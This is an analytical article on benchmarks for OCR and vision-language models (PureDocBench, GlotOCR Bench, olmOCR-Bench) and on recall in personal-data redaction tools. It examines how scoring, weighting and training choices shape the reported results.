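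Colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers of an image a few pixels apart, caused much of the difference. At the highest severity, several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams. That is plausible for charts, where a reader often has to match a thin line to its label by colour. The settings may also contribute because they are fixed in pixels, and a five-pixel shift does far more harm to letters ten pixels high than to letters sixty pixels high. If the charts have smaller print than the documents, the same setting damages them more.

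Other evidence suggests that the second part is even more fragile than 0.676 implies. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the suite's questions correctly without seeing any image. In the second part, about half of the questions it answered this way were geometry problems whose text contained everything needed to solve them. Image damage can't make these problems harder to read, so including them raises retention.

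The results for four systems on the second part show why retention should be read alongside the clean score. Worst accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

| System | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Worst accuracy | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 | 61.5% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.892 | 0.624 | 48.8% | 0.758 |
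| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 0.931 | 0.762 | 37.9% | 0.706 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 26.4% | 0.982 | 0.805 | 21.2% | 0.593 |

The pipeline in the bottom row has the highest average retention of all the systems tested but the lowest accuracy. PaddleOCR passes only text to GPT-5.1, which presumably leaves out visual information such as the height of the bars in a chart. The pipeline gets so few answers right on undamaged pages that damage has little room to lower its accuracy. The combined index correctly ranks it last.

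Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, has the best clean accuracy in the table but falls well below Gemini-3-Flash in its worst condition. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves accuracy without reliably preventing the worst failures. They also tested this by asking ordinary models to reason step by step. On charts, tables and diagrams, the clean accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct rose from 49.4% to 76.1%, while its worst-case retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594. Its worst accuracy still rose from 31% to 45%, so asking this model to reason helps a user who wants right answers from bad images.

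### Two kinds of damage at once

The main test applies one corruption at a time, so it can miss the effects of combining them. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, Cheng and colleagues combined corruptions in pairs at medium severity on the questions about documents and similar text. Their figures imply that pixelation alone lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points and snow alone by about 3.9, while the two together lowered it by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum. Pixelation removes fine detail and snow covers parts of letters, so each may destroy clues the model needs to compensate for the other. This would help explain why real photographs do so much more harm than PureDocBench's simulated pages.

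Most other pairs came closer to the sum of their separate effects, and some fell below it. The smaller differences may be chance, since even on clean images GPT-5.1's accuracy differed by five questions between this trial (61.62%) and the main test (60.58%).

The trial also suggests that the choice of corruptions may not carry over fully to other models. In the pilot, glass blur had the largest effect of the five corruptions, and six models lost an average of 44.5% of their accuracy under it. At the medium severity used in the final test, it did not lower GPT-5.1's accuracy on these questions.

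## OCR across 158 scripts in GlotOCR Bench

PureDocBench gives little idea of how well a system reads Tamil or Georgian. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode.

A script is a set of written characters, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari. Many languages can share one script, as English, Turkish and Swahili do, so a test can cover many languages but few scripts. *MORE* (2026), a benchmark of real documents, has 149 languages, and 80 of them use Latin letters. One language can also be written in several scripts. In *Mobilizing the Archive* (Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos, 2026), the books in Chuvash, a language of Russia, were in Latin letters, while the test sentences were in Cyrillic.

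### From a sentence to two images

Kargaran and colleagues collected real text, mostly from the web, and preferred sentences of 30 to 100 characters. Where a script had too little text, they used single words. They took up to 100 samples per script, but 400 each for Cyrillic, Devanagari, Arabic and Chinese characters, and 4,000 for Latin. The benchmark has 16,375 samples in total.

A program then draws each sentence as an image. A font can be listed as supporting a script but lack some of its characters, which would leave gaps in the image. The program therefore picks at random from only the fonts that contain every character in the sentence and draw each one successfully. The researchers also checked ten images per script by eye.

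Each sentence comes in two versions. The clean one has sharp letters on a white background. The aged one has a paper texture, faded ink, warped lines and lower resolution.

The benchmark sorts scripts into three tiers by how common they are on the web. The top tier contains only Latin. The middle tier has nine scripts: Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek, Hebrew, Thai, Korean, Japanese and Chinese characters. The bottom tier has the other 148, including extinct scripts as well as Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use.

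### When a sentence counts as read

The main score is the share of sentences with a character error rate (CER) of at most 5%, ignoring spaces. For example, "Paid to Ines Duarte, 1,850 EUR" has 25 characters without spaces, so it passes with one error (4%), even if that error turns 1,850 into 1,350, but fails with two (8%). A sample of fewer than 20 characters passes only if it has no errors, so the test is stricter for scripts whose samples are all single words.

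The scoring is generous in other ways. The scorer takes the lowest CER from four versions of each output: as written, reversed, in lowercase, and without combining marks (accents and vowel signs that Unicode stores separately from the letter). A model that writes every Hebrew sentence backwards can get a perfect score, even though normal searches would fail on its output. If the scorer also strips the marks from the true text, a model could omit every accent without penalty, but Kargaran and colleagues don't specify whether it does.

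A separate measure, script accuracy, is the share of outputs in the right script. An output in Gujarati letters counts as correct for a Gujarati sentence even if every word is wrong.

### Results by tier

The table shows the percentage of sentences that eight of the models read acceptably, averaged over the scripts in each tier.

| Model | Latin | Nine middle scripts | Other 148 | Mean over tiers |
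| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3 | 82.7 | 7.7 | 61.9 |
| dots.mocr | 93.1 | 78.1 | 7.7 | 59.6 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8 | 78.3 | 7.7 | 59.3 |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3 | 73.9 | 3.4 | 54.2 |
| olmOCR-2 | 90.5 | 63.8 | 0.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 1.6 | 50.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 79.8 | 48.6 | 2.0 | 43.5 |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |

Kargaran and colleagues conclude that even the strongest frontier models fail beyond thirty scripts, but the two commercial models they tested were GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already replaced, and a light version of Gemini. The scores date from April 2026, and stronger models may well read more scripts.

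Gemini's 7.7% across the 148 scripts comes mostly from 12 of them, in which it reads 63% to 99% of the sentences. It reads 1% to 32% of the sentences in six others and none in the remaining 130.

Kargaran and colleagues describe a sharp drop between the middle and bottom tiers and suggest that performance depends on whether a model has passed a threshold of training on a script. The results for individual scripts fit a threshold, but it falls within the bottom tier. Gemini scores 99% on Tamil and 97% on Armenian, which are in the bottom tier, but 61% on Hebrew and 59% on Arabic, which are in the middle tier.

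The three models that tie at 7.7% also read different scripts:

| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Georgian | 89% | 97% |
| Odia (eastern India) | 82% | 0% |
| Malayalam | 81% | 35% |
| Tibetan | 19% | 76% |
| Ethiopic | 19% | 65% |
| Thaana (Maldives) | 0% | 69% |
| Cherokee | 0% | 0% |

A library could send its Odia books to Gemini and its Thaana books to dots.ocr, and do much better than with either alone.

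Scores also vary between languages that share a script. Most models have a median above 90% for Latin-script languages, but some of those languages score far lower. One cause is letters that English lacks, such as the Icelandic þ, which models tend to read as p.

### Three averages from the same results

The published overall score for Gemini is the mean of its three tier scores:

(95.3 + 82.7 + 7.7) / 3 = 61.9

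Giving each of the 158 scripts the same weight produces a very different number:

(1 × 95.3 + 9 × 82.7 + 148 × 7.7) / 158 = 12.5

A third option is to count every sentence equally, which gives 40.8%.

| Average over | Weight of Latin | Gemini's score | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers | 33.3% | 61.9% | How good is the model if each tier matters equally? |
| Sentences | 24.4% | 40.8% | What share of the test's sentences did it read? |
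| Scripts | 0.6% | 12.5% | How likely is it to read a sentence in a script picked at random? |

The mean over tiers keeps the tier of 148 scripts from dominating the average, but it gives Latin 148 times the weight of Georgian, which is in that tier. The mean over scripts measures how much of the world's writing a model covers, but it gives Georgian the same weight as a script that survives in a few inscriptions. The mean over sentences depends on how many Latin sentences the researchers included, and would have been higher with 8,000 instead of 4,000.

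Averaging scores over tiers or over scripts can change which model ranks higher. olmOCR-2 beats PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 by 51.5% to 43.5% when scores are averaged over tiers, but PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 leads by 5.1% to 4.5% when they are averaged over scripts. This is because PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 reads Tamil, Telugu and Tibetan well, while olmOCR-2 reads almost no text in any of those scripts.

A library would do best to weight each script's score by that script's share of its pages. Gemini's expected score on text like the benchmark's is 93% for a collection that is 70% Latin script, 20% Cyrillic and 10% Georgian, and zero for a collection entirely in Thaana.

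Differences in weighting and coverage also explain why the same models score much better on other tests. Meng and colleagues rendered sentences in over 200 languages as PDFs and found that dots.ocr had a mean CER of 7.9%, compared with about 78% over the 158 scripts of GlotOCR Bench. They averaged over languages, and those languages use only 31 scripts, so their test left out most of the scripts that dots.ocr can't read. In *MORE*, HunyuanOCR has an average text score of 89.3 out of 100. It scores 97.5 on Latin script but only 63.1 on a group of South and Southeast Asian scripts, and weighting the six script groups equally lowers its average to 82.6.

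### Fluent text in a familiar script

A model that meets an unfamiliar script usually writes something in a script it knows. For Gujarati, that is often Devanagari, the script of Hindi. These are the shares of outputs of each kind, averaged over all the scripts:

| Model | Right script | Another script | Empty | Stray digits, symbols and the like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 70.2% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
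| dots.ocr | 15.8% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 3.8% |
| olmOCR-2 | 14.4% | 81.7% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Mean of 14 models | 12.5% | 68.4% | 6.0% | 13.1% |

(The 12.5% here has nothing to do with Gemini's mean over scripts, which happens to be the same.)

Gemini and dots.ocr have equal scores on the bottom tier, but dots.ocr returned nothing for 42% of the samples. A program can easily detect an empty output and pass the page to a person. If a model instead returns clean Devanagari for a page in another script, the error is likely to go unnoticed, and an NER program would process the text as Hindi.

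Models sometimes substituted a related script, writing Greek for Coptic, Arabic for Syriac, and Tamil for Grantha, an old script of southern India. Such output may still be useful. Most Gujarati letters have a counterpart in Devanagari, for example, so a model might write the right sounds in the wrong script, and software could convert them back. CER would still count every letter as wrong, so the scores don't show how often this happens.

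A library that knows which script a book uses can automatically check that the output uses it. This would catch Devanagari in place of Gujarati, but it would miss wrong text in the correct script. Gemini produced Thaana letters for all 100 Thaana sentences but transcribed none of them acceptably. GPT-4.1 did the same with Khmer and Ethiopic. Anyone who can't read these scripts would have trouble telling such output from a good transcription.

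Kargaran and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did only slightly better when given the language, the script and a list of the exact characters in the image. Its score rose by an average of 0.7 points over 149 scripts, and for 125 of them it didn't change. The main exception was Chinese characters, with a gain of over 20 points, probably because the list ruled out thousands of similar characters. For most other scripts, GPT-4.1 apparently couldn't match the shapes in the image to the characters on the list.

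All 14 models scored zero on Newar, Sharada and Grantha, in both acceptance and script accuracy. More training could fix this. *UniLipi* (2026) presents a model trained on historical Indian manuscripts, and its character error rate is 5.1% on Newar, 5.2% on Sharada and 12.4% on Grantha.

The same kind of failure occurs on real scans, though less often when the models can read the script. *Reading or Guessing* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on old Greek and Arabic editions. All five models sometimes put Latin letters in Arabic lines. The traditional programs, which can output only the characters they were built to recognise, did not. Tesseract still had the highest median CER on the Arabic lines, 24.6%, while Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had the lowest, 3.1%.

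Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried to prevent such errors by blocking all characters from other scripts. In Arabic, this barely changed the error rates of four models and ruined the output of the fifth. In Greek, it raised every model's median CER by at least 12 points, perhaps partly because some models have very few Greek tokens.

### Small samples, single fonts and clean lines

The benchmark has fewer than 100 samples for 68 of the 158 scripts. Nüshu, a script used by women in southern China, has five, and two scripts have one each. A model that fails on all five Nüshu samples could still have a true success rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence), compared with up to 3% for a model that fails on all of 100 samples.

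The evidence is stronger for the 68 scripts together. They have 2,275 samples, and the 14 models produced only one output in the right script in nearly 32,000 attempts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Without these scripts, Gemini's mean over scripts would be 22% instead of 12.5%, so the mean depends heavily on how many rare scripts a benchmark includes.

GlotOCR Bench is also limited by the fonts it had available, with 1,907 families for Latin but a median of one for scripts in the bottom tier. Gemini's high scores on some of these scripts may therefore show only that it can read one clean font. The lack of fonts is a less likely explanation for the zero scores, since a single clean font should make a script easier to read. Mongolian may be an exception, because the program renders it horizontally and Mongolian readers are used to vertical lines.

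The images are also much simpler than real pages, with one short text and no columns, stamps or handwriting. The aged versions add some difficulty. Kargaran and colleagues ran six of the better models on them, and every model did worse in every tier. On Latin, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its score and olmOCR-2 lost 19.7%. They call GPT-4.1 the most robust of the six on Latin, but olmOCR-2 started higher, so both scored around 72% on the aged images. Scores fell by more points in the middle tier than on Latin. In the bottom tier they fell by few points because they were already low, but the loss was larger as a share of the score.

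This ageing is simulated, and in PureDocBench simulated damage lowered scores much less than photographing the pages did. A model that fails on the clean images will probably fail on scans too, but a high score doesn't guarantee good results on an old book.

Future scores may be harder to interpret. The licence forbids training on the benchmark's images, but the researchers released the program that generates them, which anyone can use to make training images from other text. Rendered text can be enough to build a working system. *From Zero to OCR* (2026) describes one for printed Kashmiri, made from a collection of text and four fonts. But if a script has only one available font, the training and test images would have identical letter shapes. A model's score on the benchmark could then rise from 0% to 90% even if the model couldn't read a book printed in any other font.

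## Checking facts on a page with olmOCR-Bench

GlotOCR Bench can accept a sentence with a wrong amount in it. A tester who cares about the amount can check directly whether "1,850" appears in the output. olmOCR-Bench, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), consists of yes-or-no checks like this one, which a program runs. *Unlocking Trillions of Tokens in PDFs with Vision Language Models*, by Poznanski, Rangapur and colleagues, describes 7,010 checks on 1,402 single-page PDFs. These checks compare the output with what is on the page, whereas LangTest's pass rates compare a model's output with its own earlier output.

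### The checks and their tolerances

| Check | Number | Passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text present | 721 | a passage, usually one to three sentences, is in the output |
| Text absent | 823 | a header, footer or page number is not in the output |
| Reading order | 1,061 | one passage comes before another |
| Table | 1,020 | a cell has a given value and the right neighbour, such as "4.5%" with "2.4%" above it |
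| Formula | 3,385 | the formula has the right symbols in the right positions |

Every page also gets a baseline check. The output must contain some letters or digits, must not end in a long repetition, and must not include Chinese or Japanese characters or emoji.

Before comparing text, the scorer standardizes spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and hyphens, and removes bold and italics. Each text check then allows a set number of character edits, which can be zero. EvalScope's *olmOCR-Bench*, the documentation for a tool that runs the benchmark, shows two checks for footers on a Spanish page. One allows two edits in 72 characters, and the other allows four in a longer text. Both test that the footer is absent from the output, so they fail if the model transcribes it with one or two errors but pass if the model garbles it badly enough.

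A presence check that allows even one edit will accept 1,350 in place of 1,850, so a tester who needs the exact amount has to allow no edits. Presence and reading-order checks are case-sensitive by default, so a model that wrote every name in lowercase would lose points.

For formulas, a program called KaTeX draws the true formula and records where each symbol lies. The scorer then searches the output for a formula with the same symbols in the same relative positions, even if the underlying code differs.

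### A formula that looks worse and passes

*The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) compares two transcriptions of a formula containing an italic x with a bar over it. Both are in LaTeX, a code for typesetting mathematics.

| Output | Difference from the true code | Edit distance | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | Extra braces and spaces, and another command for the bar | 37.84 | passes |
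| Model B | The x is marked as ordinary text | 9.33 | fails |

Marking the x as text adds seven characters, which makes the code about 75 characters long, and 7/75 is 9.33%. When drawn, model A's formula looks like the original, but model B's x is upright instead of italic. The formula with the wrong symbol therefore gets the better edit distance score. An upright x and an italic x can mean different things in mathematics, although many readers would probably guess the intended meaning here.

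A second example from the same paper has a more serious error. A table lists models with their size, if known, and their score. The row for "moOCR" has no size and a score of 0.4. One output bolds each heading cell instead of the whole heading row, which gives it an edit distance of 32.08, but it passes. The other fails with an edit distance of only 3.70 because it puts 0.4 in the size column and leaves the score empty.

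Checks can also accept several right answers. A figure caption may reasonably come before or after the text beside it, but a reference transcription has to put it in one place. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) point out in *olmOCR 2* that edit distance then penalises the other placement, and can give partial credit to an output that puts the caption in the middle of the text. A reading-order check can require the two halves of the text to follow each other and ignore the caption's position.

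### Scores by kind of page

The benchmark has seven kinds of page. The overall score is the plain average of their seven pass rates and the baseline pass rate. These are the results for four systems, with Nanonets OCR-3 from IDP Leaderboard's *OlmOCR Bench*, Chandra OCR 2 from CodeSOTA's *olmOCR-Bench*, and the other two from *The OLMOCR Project*:

| Kind of page | Nanonets OCR-3 | Chandra OCR 2 | olmOCR 2 | GPT-4.1 |
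| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old scans | 49.6 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Tables | 94.2 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 72.7 |
| Long, tiny text | 93.4 | 92.1 | 83.0 | 60.2 |
| Multiple columns | 87.6 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 72.5 |
| Headers and footers | 96.6 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 93.6 |
| Recent maths papers | 89.2 | 90.2 | 83.3 | 53.7 |
| Old maths books | 88.9 | 89.3 | 80.8 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 87.4 | 85.9 | 82.3 | 71.0 |

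The highest overall score on CodeSOTA's list is 87.6, for Infinity-Parser2-Pro. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer general-purpose models would probably do better.

A library that wants to transcribe historical letters would learn little from the overall scores. The best system in the table passes 87% of the checks on average but only half of those on old scans, which are letters and typewritten documents from the Library of Congress. Chandra's overall score rose from 83.1 to 85.9 between its first and second versions, while its score on old scans fell from 50.4 to 49.8. The baseline check also raises the average, because nearly every system passes it. Without it, olmOCR 2 would average 79.8.

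A model can fail half the checks while misreading much less than half the text. For example, if a model gets 2% of characters wrong, with the errors spread at random, a 100-character passage has a 13% chance of having no errors and a 68% chance of having at most two. The pass rate depends heavily on the length of the passages and the number of edits each check allows, so it can't be converted into a character error rate.

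How to interpret the score for headers and footers depends on whether the user wants that text. The benchmark treats it as clutter, so a model that transcribes a page number fails the test. Nanonets-OCR2-3B scored 32.1 on these pages but was among the best on tiny text. LightOnOCR-2-1B is designed to transcribe the full page, and its developers left the category out and reported an average of 83.2 over the rest. CodeSOTA lists this score just above the first Chandra's 83.1, which includes the category. Over the same seven pass rates, the first Chandra averages 82.0. If LightOnOCR-2-1B had scored zero on headers and footers, its official average would be 72.8.

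Scores from different publications are even harder to compare. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 31.5 in the 2025 papers and 61.3 in *The OLMOCR Project*, probably because the prompts or settings changed. This difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst systems in the table above.

### From checks to training rewards

A program that can mark an answer can also train a model. To build olmOCR 2, released in October 2025, Poznanski and colleagues started with a vision-language model that they had fine-tuned on about 268,000 transcribed pages. They then needed many more checks than people could write by hand, so they generated them:

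1. They picked real pages with difficult content, such as formulas.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 described each page's layout, wrote a similar page in HTML, and corrected it after comparing the result with the original.
3. A program derived the checks from the HTML. Text tagged as a footer became an absence check, for example, and randomly chosen table cells became table checks.

This produced 30,381 checks for 2,186 pages, about 14 per page, at a cost of 12 cents a page. As in PureDocBench, the page images and the correct answers came from the same code, so they still matched if Claude misread a word on the original page.

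During training, the model transcribed each page 28 times. The reward for each attempt was the share of checks it passed, so passing four of six gave 0.67. The training method compares the 28 attempts and makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the better ones. The model also received smaller rewards for stopping properly and for beginning with details such as the page's language. The researchers trained the model six times with different random seeds and averaged the resulting models.

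Ai2's *olmOCR 2* (2025), the announcement of the model, credits it with raising the score on tables from 72.9 to 84.9. But the new version had also learned from a newer set of transcribed pages. The technical report gives the scores in between, which make it possible to separate the two changes:

| Kind of page | Older transcriptions | Newer transcriptions | After reward training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
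| Recent maths papers | 78.6 | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Tables | 72.9 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Multiple columns | 77.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Long, tiny text | 81.2 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| Old scans | 43.9 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| Overall | 78.5 | 78.3 | 82.4 |

Five of the 12 points gained on tables, and most of the gain on multiple columns, came with the new transcriptions. Reward training and the averaging of six models together added 12.2 points on recent maths papers but only 2.1 on old scans. *The OLMOCR Project* suggests that faded and damaged text is difficult mainly because the letters are hard to recognise, and that rewards for correct structure do little to help with this.

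### Training and testing with the same kind of check

olmOCR 2 practised on the kind of check that later scored it. Ai2 acknowledges that both use the same framework, and writes that it never trained the model on the benchmark's documents or checks. The researchers removed benchmark documents from the training data by comparing web addresses. This would miss a copy of the same document at another address, though a few such copies could hardly explain a gain of 12 points.

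Training on separate documents prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn what the benchmark rewards. A model rewarded for leaving out footers will leave them out, which raises its score without making it read more accurately. Transcribing a sentence that no check covers does not raise its score. The developers built the benchmark only after training the first olmOCR model, to avoid tuning that model to it, but they also used it to guide their work. *The OLMOCR Project* calls it a "development suite" and describes repeated rounds of finding errors, adding checks and improving the system. Choosing prompts and settings by their benchmark score favours olmOCR over systems whose developers did not do so, even without training on the benchmark's pages.

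Infinity-Parser, a rival model, provides some evidence that the advantage is small. Its developers rewarded it for low edit distance, the right number of paragraphs and correct structure. By their own measurement, its October 2025 version scored 82.5 on olmOCR-Bench, against 82.4 for olmOCR 2. If that version used the published reward, a model can do as well on the checks without training on them. The comparison also doesn't show that yes-or-no rewards work better than edit distance, although the two models differ in their training data too.

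olmOCR 2 also read more of the Latin-script sentences in GlotOCR Bench than GPT-4.1 did, so its skill is not confined to Ai2's own checks. But those images have no tables, columns or formulas, where the reward training helped most. A more direct test would compare the model before and after reward training on complete reference transcriptions. Poznanski and colleagues report that comparison only for olmOCR-Bench.

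### Facts nobody thought to check

LlamaIndex's *OlmOCR-Bench Review* argues that the benchmark covers too few of the documents that businesses use, such as invoices, forms and financial statements. LlamaIndex sells a competing OCR product, but the list of page types supports its point. Three of the seven types are old scans or mathematics, and several others draw on academic papers. Nearly all the pages are in English, and the baseline check would fail even a perfect transcription of a Chinese page, so a good score is not evidence of accuracy on most of the scripts in GlotOCR Bench.

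LlamaIndex also objects that language models helped write many of the checks, which could favour models trained on those models' output. People reviewed the checks, which should remove plain errors but not a bias towards tables that the model helping to write the checks could already read. Still, a model can fail checks it helped write. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the text for the header and footer checks and scored 35.0 on them.

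The checks cover only part of each page, which is a more basic weakness. There are five per page on average, and a table check covers one cell and its neighbours. Suppose an invoice has 40 lines and the checks cover four of them. If a model changes one digit on a random line, the checks have at most a 10% chance of catching it. If the model leaves out ten lines in a row, it may still pass every check.

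Edit distance covers every character, so it would register both errors. Leaving out ten of the 40 lines would give a CER of about 25%, which is hard to miss, but the changed digit would add only 0.08 percentage points. Edit distance is therefore the safer measure for large omissions, while a small error in an important fact needs a separate check.

Edit distance also requires a complete and correct transcription of every page, and it penalises acceptable variations. LlamaIndex's *OmniDocBench is Saturated, What’s Next for OCR Benchmarks?* describes a table that the company's product transcribed without merged cells and with scientific notation in HTML instead of LaTeX. The content was right, but the table got a similarity score of 0.63 out of 1. Models tuned to such a measure may learn to copy the reference's formatting, much as models trained on checks may learn to drop footers.

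Testers can combine character error rate with fact checks on their own documents. LlamaIndex recommends having people transcribe as few as five to 20 representative documents. From a full transcription, a program can calculate the character error rate and generate an exact-match check for every amount, date and account number. However, 20 documents are too few to measure rare errors.

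## Missed names and numbers in personal-data detection

Hospitals, courts and companies often have to redact documents, or remove personal details, before sharing them. Software does this by finding and covering each name, address or number. A single missed item can expose someone, and publishing a patient's name can't be undone.

Recall matters more than precision in personal-data detection, because a miss exposes personal data while a false alarm only hides a harmless word. F1 weights the two equally, so it can mislead. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested a free OpenAI model that marks personal data. On medical text, the model had a precision of 0.32, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.46. On English financial documents, it had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.49 and an F1 of 0.55. Its F1 was higher on the financial documents even though it missed about half of the items there,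 compared with fewer than one in five in the medical text.

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) counts a name as masked only if the program masks every mention, because a single missed mention still reveals the name, as *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) points out. TAB also reports recall separately for direct identifiers, such as full names and case numbers, and for details such as dates and places.

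### Clean and messy records

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how well detectors cope with untidy writing. They wrote sentence templates and filled them with invented names, addresses and numbers. Ten templates produced 100 clean examples with 350 personal items. Another 56 produced 560 difficult examples with 2,330 items, 80 examples of each of these kinds:

| Kind | Example | Items per example |
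| --- | --- | --- |
| Several types mixed | "my ip is 192.168.1.1 ssn 123-45-6789" | 5.6 |
| Run-on text | "john smith i live at 45 oak st boston ma" | 4.9 |
| Abbreviations | "nm: John addr: 123 Main NY" | 4.5 |
| Two languages | "my nombre is Carlos I live en New York" | 4.0 |
| Typos | "my name is jonh smth i live in san franciso" | 3.6 |
| Conversational | "hey my buddy mike lives in nyc" | 3.4 |
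| Ambiguous names | "I work at Amazon in Seattle and my manager is Alexa" | 3.1 |

The comparison covered an NER model from spaCy, Microsoft's free tool Presidio, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the personal items. Presidio uses fixed patterns for items such as card numbers and, by default, spaCy's tagger for names.

Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detection as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the true item, even partially. They scored each system only on the types it fully supports. For spaCy, these were just people and places, so the overall scores are not a fair ranking of the three systems.

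| System | F1, clean | F1, difficult | Recall, clean | Recall, difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spaCy | 0.755 | 0.691 | 0.853 | 0.706 |
| Presidio | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Qwen | 0.921 | 0.848 | 0.917 | 0.787 |

F1 fell by only 0.057 to 0.073. Recall fell by about twice as much, but precision hardly changed, which kept F1 up. The losses were also very uneven across types, as recall for Presidio and Qwen shows:

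| Type | Presidio, clean | Presidio, difficult | Qwen, clean | Qwen, difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.967 | 0.951 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Places | 0.725 | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.471 |
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| Phone numbers | 0.800 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| US Social Security numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| IP addresses | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.863 |
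| Card numbers | 0.900 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.543 |
| Dates of birth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Postal addresses | not scored | not scored | 1.000 | 0.981 |

Zafar and Nowaczyk stress that recall on places collapsed in all three systems. But spaCy's recall on people and places was identical to Presidio's, presumably because Presidio was running spaCy's tagger, so the result comes from only two independent systems.

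Qwen's two largest losses also overstate how much personal data would stay visible after redaction. The model often marked a whole string such as "6766 Felicia Shore Apt. 512 Ricebury" as a postal address, and the scorer counted the town as a missed place. Qwen also labelled many card numbers as Social Security numbers, which the scorer counted as misses. A program that blacks out everything the model marks would have hidden both the towns and the card numbers. The overlap rule, by contrast, understates what stays visible, because it counts a half-covered name as found. Counting how many characters of each item stay visible, whatever its label, would avoid both problems.

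### Why the three systems fail differently

Typos separated the systems most. These are the F1 scores for four of the seven kinds of difficult text:

| Kind | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | 0.522 | 0.659 | 0.869 |
| Two languages | 0.660 | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Run-on text | 0.683 | 0.786 | 0.873 |
| Conversational | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.833 |

Qwen scored slightly higher on typos than its average over all the difficult text. It has probably seen many misspelt words in training, whereas spaCy's tagger depends more on familiar forms.

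A rule matches a fixed pattern, such as three, two and four digits separated by hyphens. Messy text around the number makes no difference, which explains Presidio's perfect recall on Social Security numbers. But a small change to the item itself can stop the rule from matching. Presidio missed email addresses written like "eugenewalker at example dot com" and phone numbers with an extension. Loose rules also cause false alarms. Presidio found every date of birth in the difficult text, but about half of the items it marked as dates of birth were something else, such as the number 6574.

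A tagger labels words based on their form and the words around them. spaCy labelled the place name "East David" as a person, and without punctuation it failed to detect where a name ended, so it marked "Kimberly Snyder DVM dob" as one person. Qwen generates its answer as text, so it can make errors that the other two can't. It returned an empty list for one chatty message containing a name and an email address, and 14 of its 560 outputs on the difficult text were not in a readable format, so every item in those records was lost.

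*RAT-Bench* (2026) also reports that NER-based tools lost much of their recall when names or addresses were spelled out or otherwise disguised, while language models often kept theirs.

Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest running all three systems and merging the results, but they did not test this. On difficult text, Presidio missed 30% of the card numbers and Qwen missed 46%. If the misses were independent, both would miss about 14% of the card numbers. If Qwen missed every card number that Presidio missed, both would miss 30%. Merging would also combine the systems' false alarms.

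The data limit what these scores can predict. The 560 examples contain only 56 different wordings, because each template is used for ten examples. Many of the towns, such as "Salaston", do not exist, which makes places harder to recognise than in real records. Both sets use invented towns, so this doesn't by itself explain the drop in scores between them. However, the sets also differ in their sentences and mix of items, so comparing them is not a paired test. The models are also modest, and results from a three-billion-parameter language model with no training for the task are weak evidence of what the best current models would miss.

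### The chance that a whole record is covered

A record is safe to release only if the detector finds everything in it. If it finds each item with probability r, independently of the others, then for a record with n items:

chance of full coverage = r^n

Qwen's recall was 0.917 on the clean text, which had 3.5 items per record, and 0.787 on the difficult text, which had 4.2. Raising recall to the power of the number of items per record estimates the share of records in which Qwen finds every item. This share halves from 74% (0.917^3.5) on the clean text to about 37% (0.787^4.2) on the difficult text, while F1 falls by only 0.073.

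Real misses are seldom fully independent, and the same recall can go with very different results. Suppose a detector misses 85 of the 400 items in 100 records with four items each:

| Where the 85 misses fall | Records fully covered |
| --- | --- |
| One each in 85 records | 15 |
| Independently of one another | about 38 |
| In as few records as possible | 78 |

Some of Qwen's misses were bunched in 14 records where its output was unreadable. If those records had the average number of items, they account for about 12% of everything it missed. Treating the remaining misses as independent raises the estimate from 37% to about 40%. Unreadable outputs are easy to catch, because a program can check the format and run the model again.

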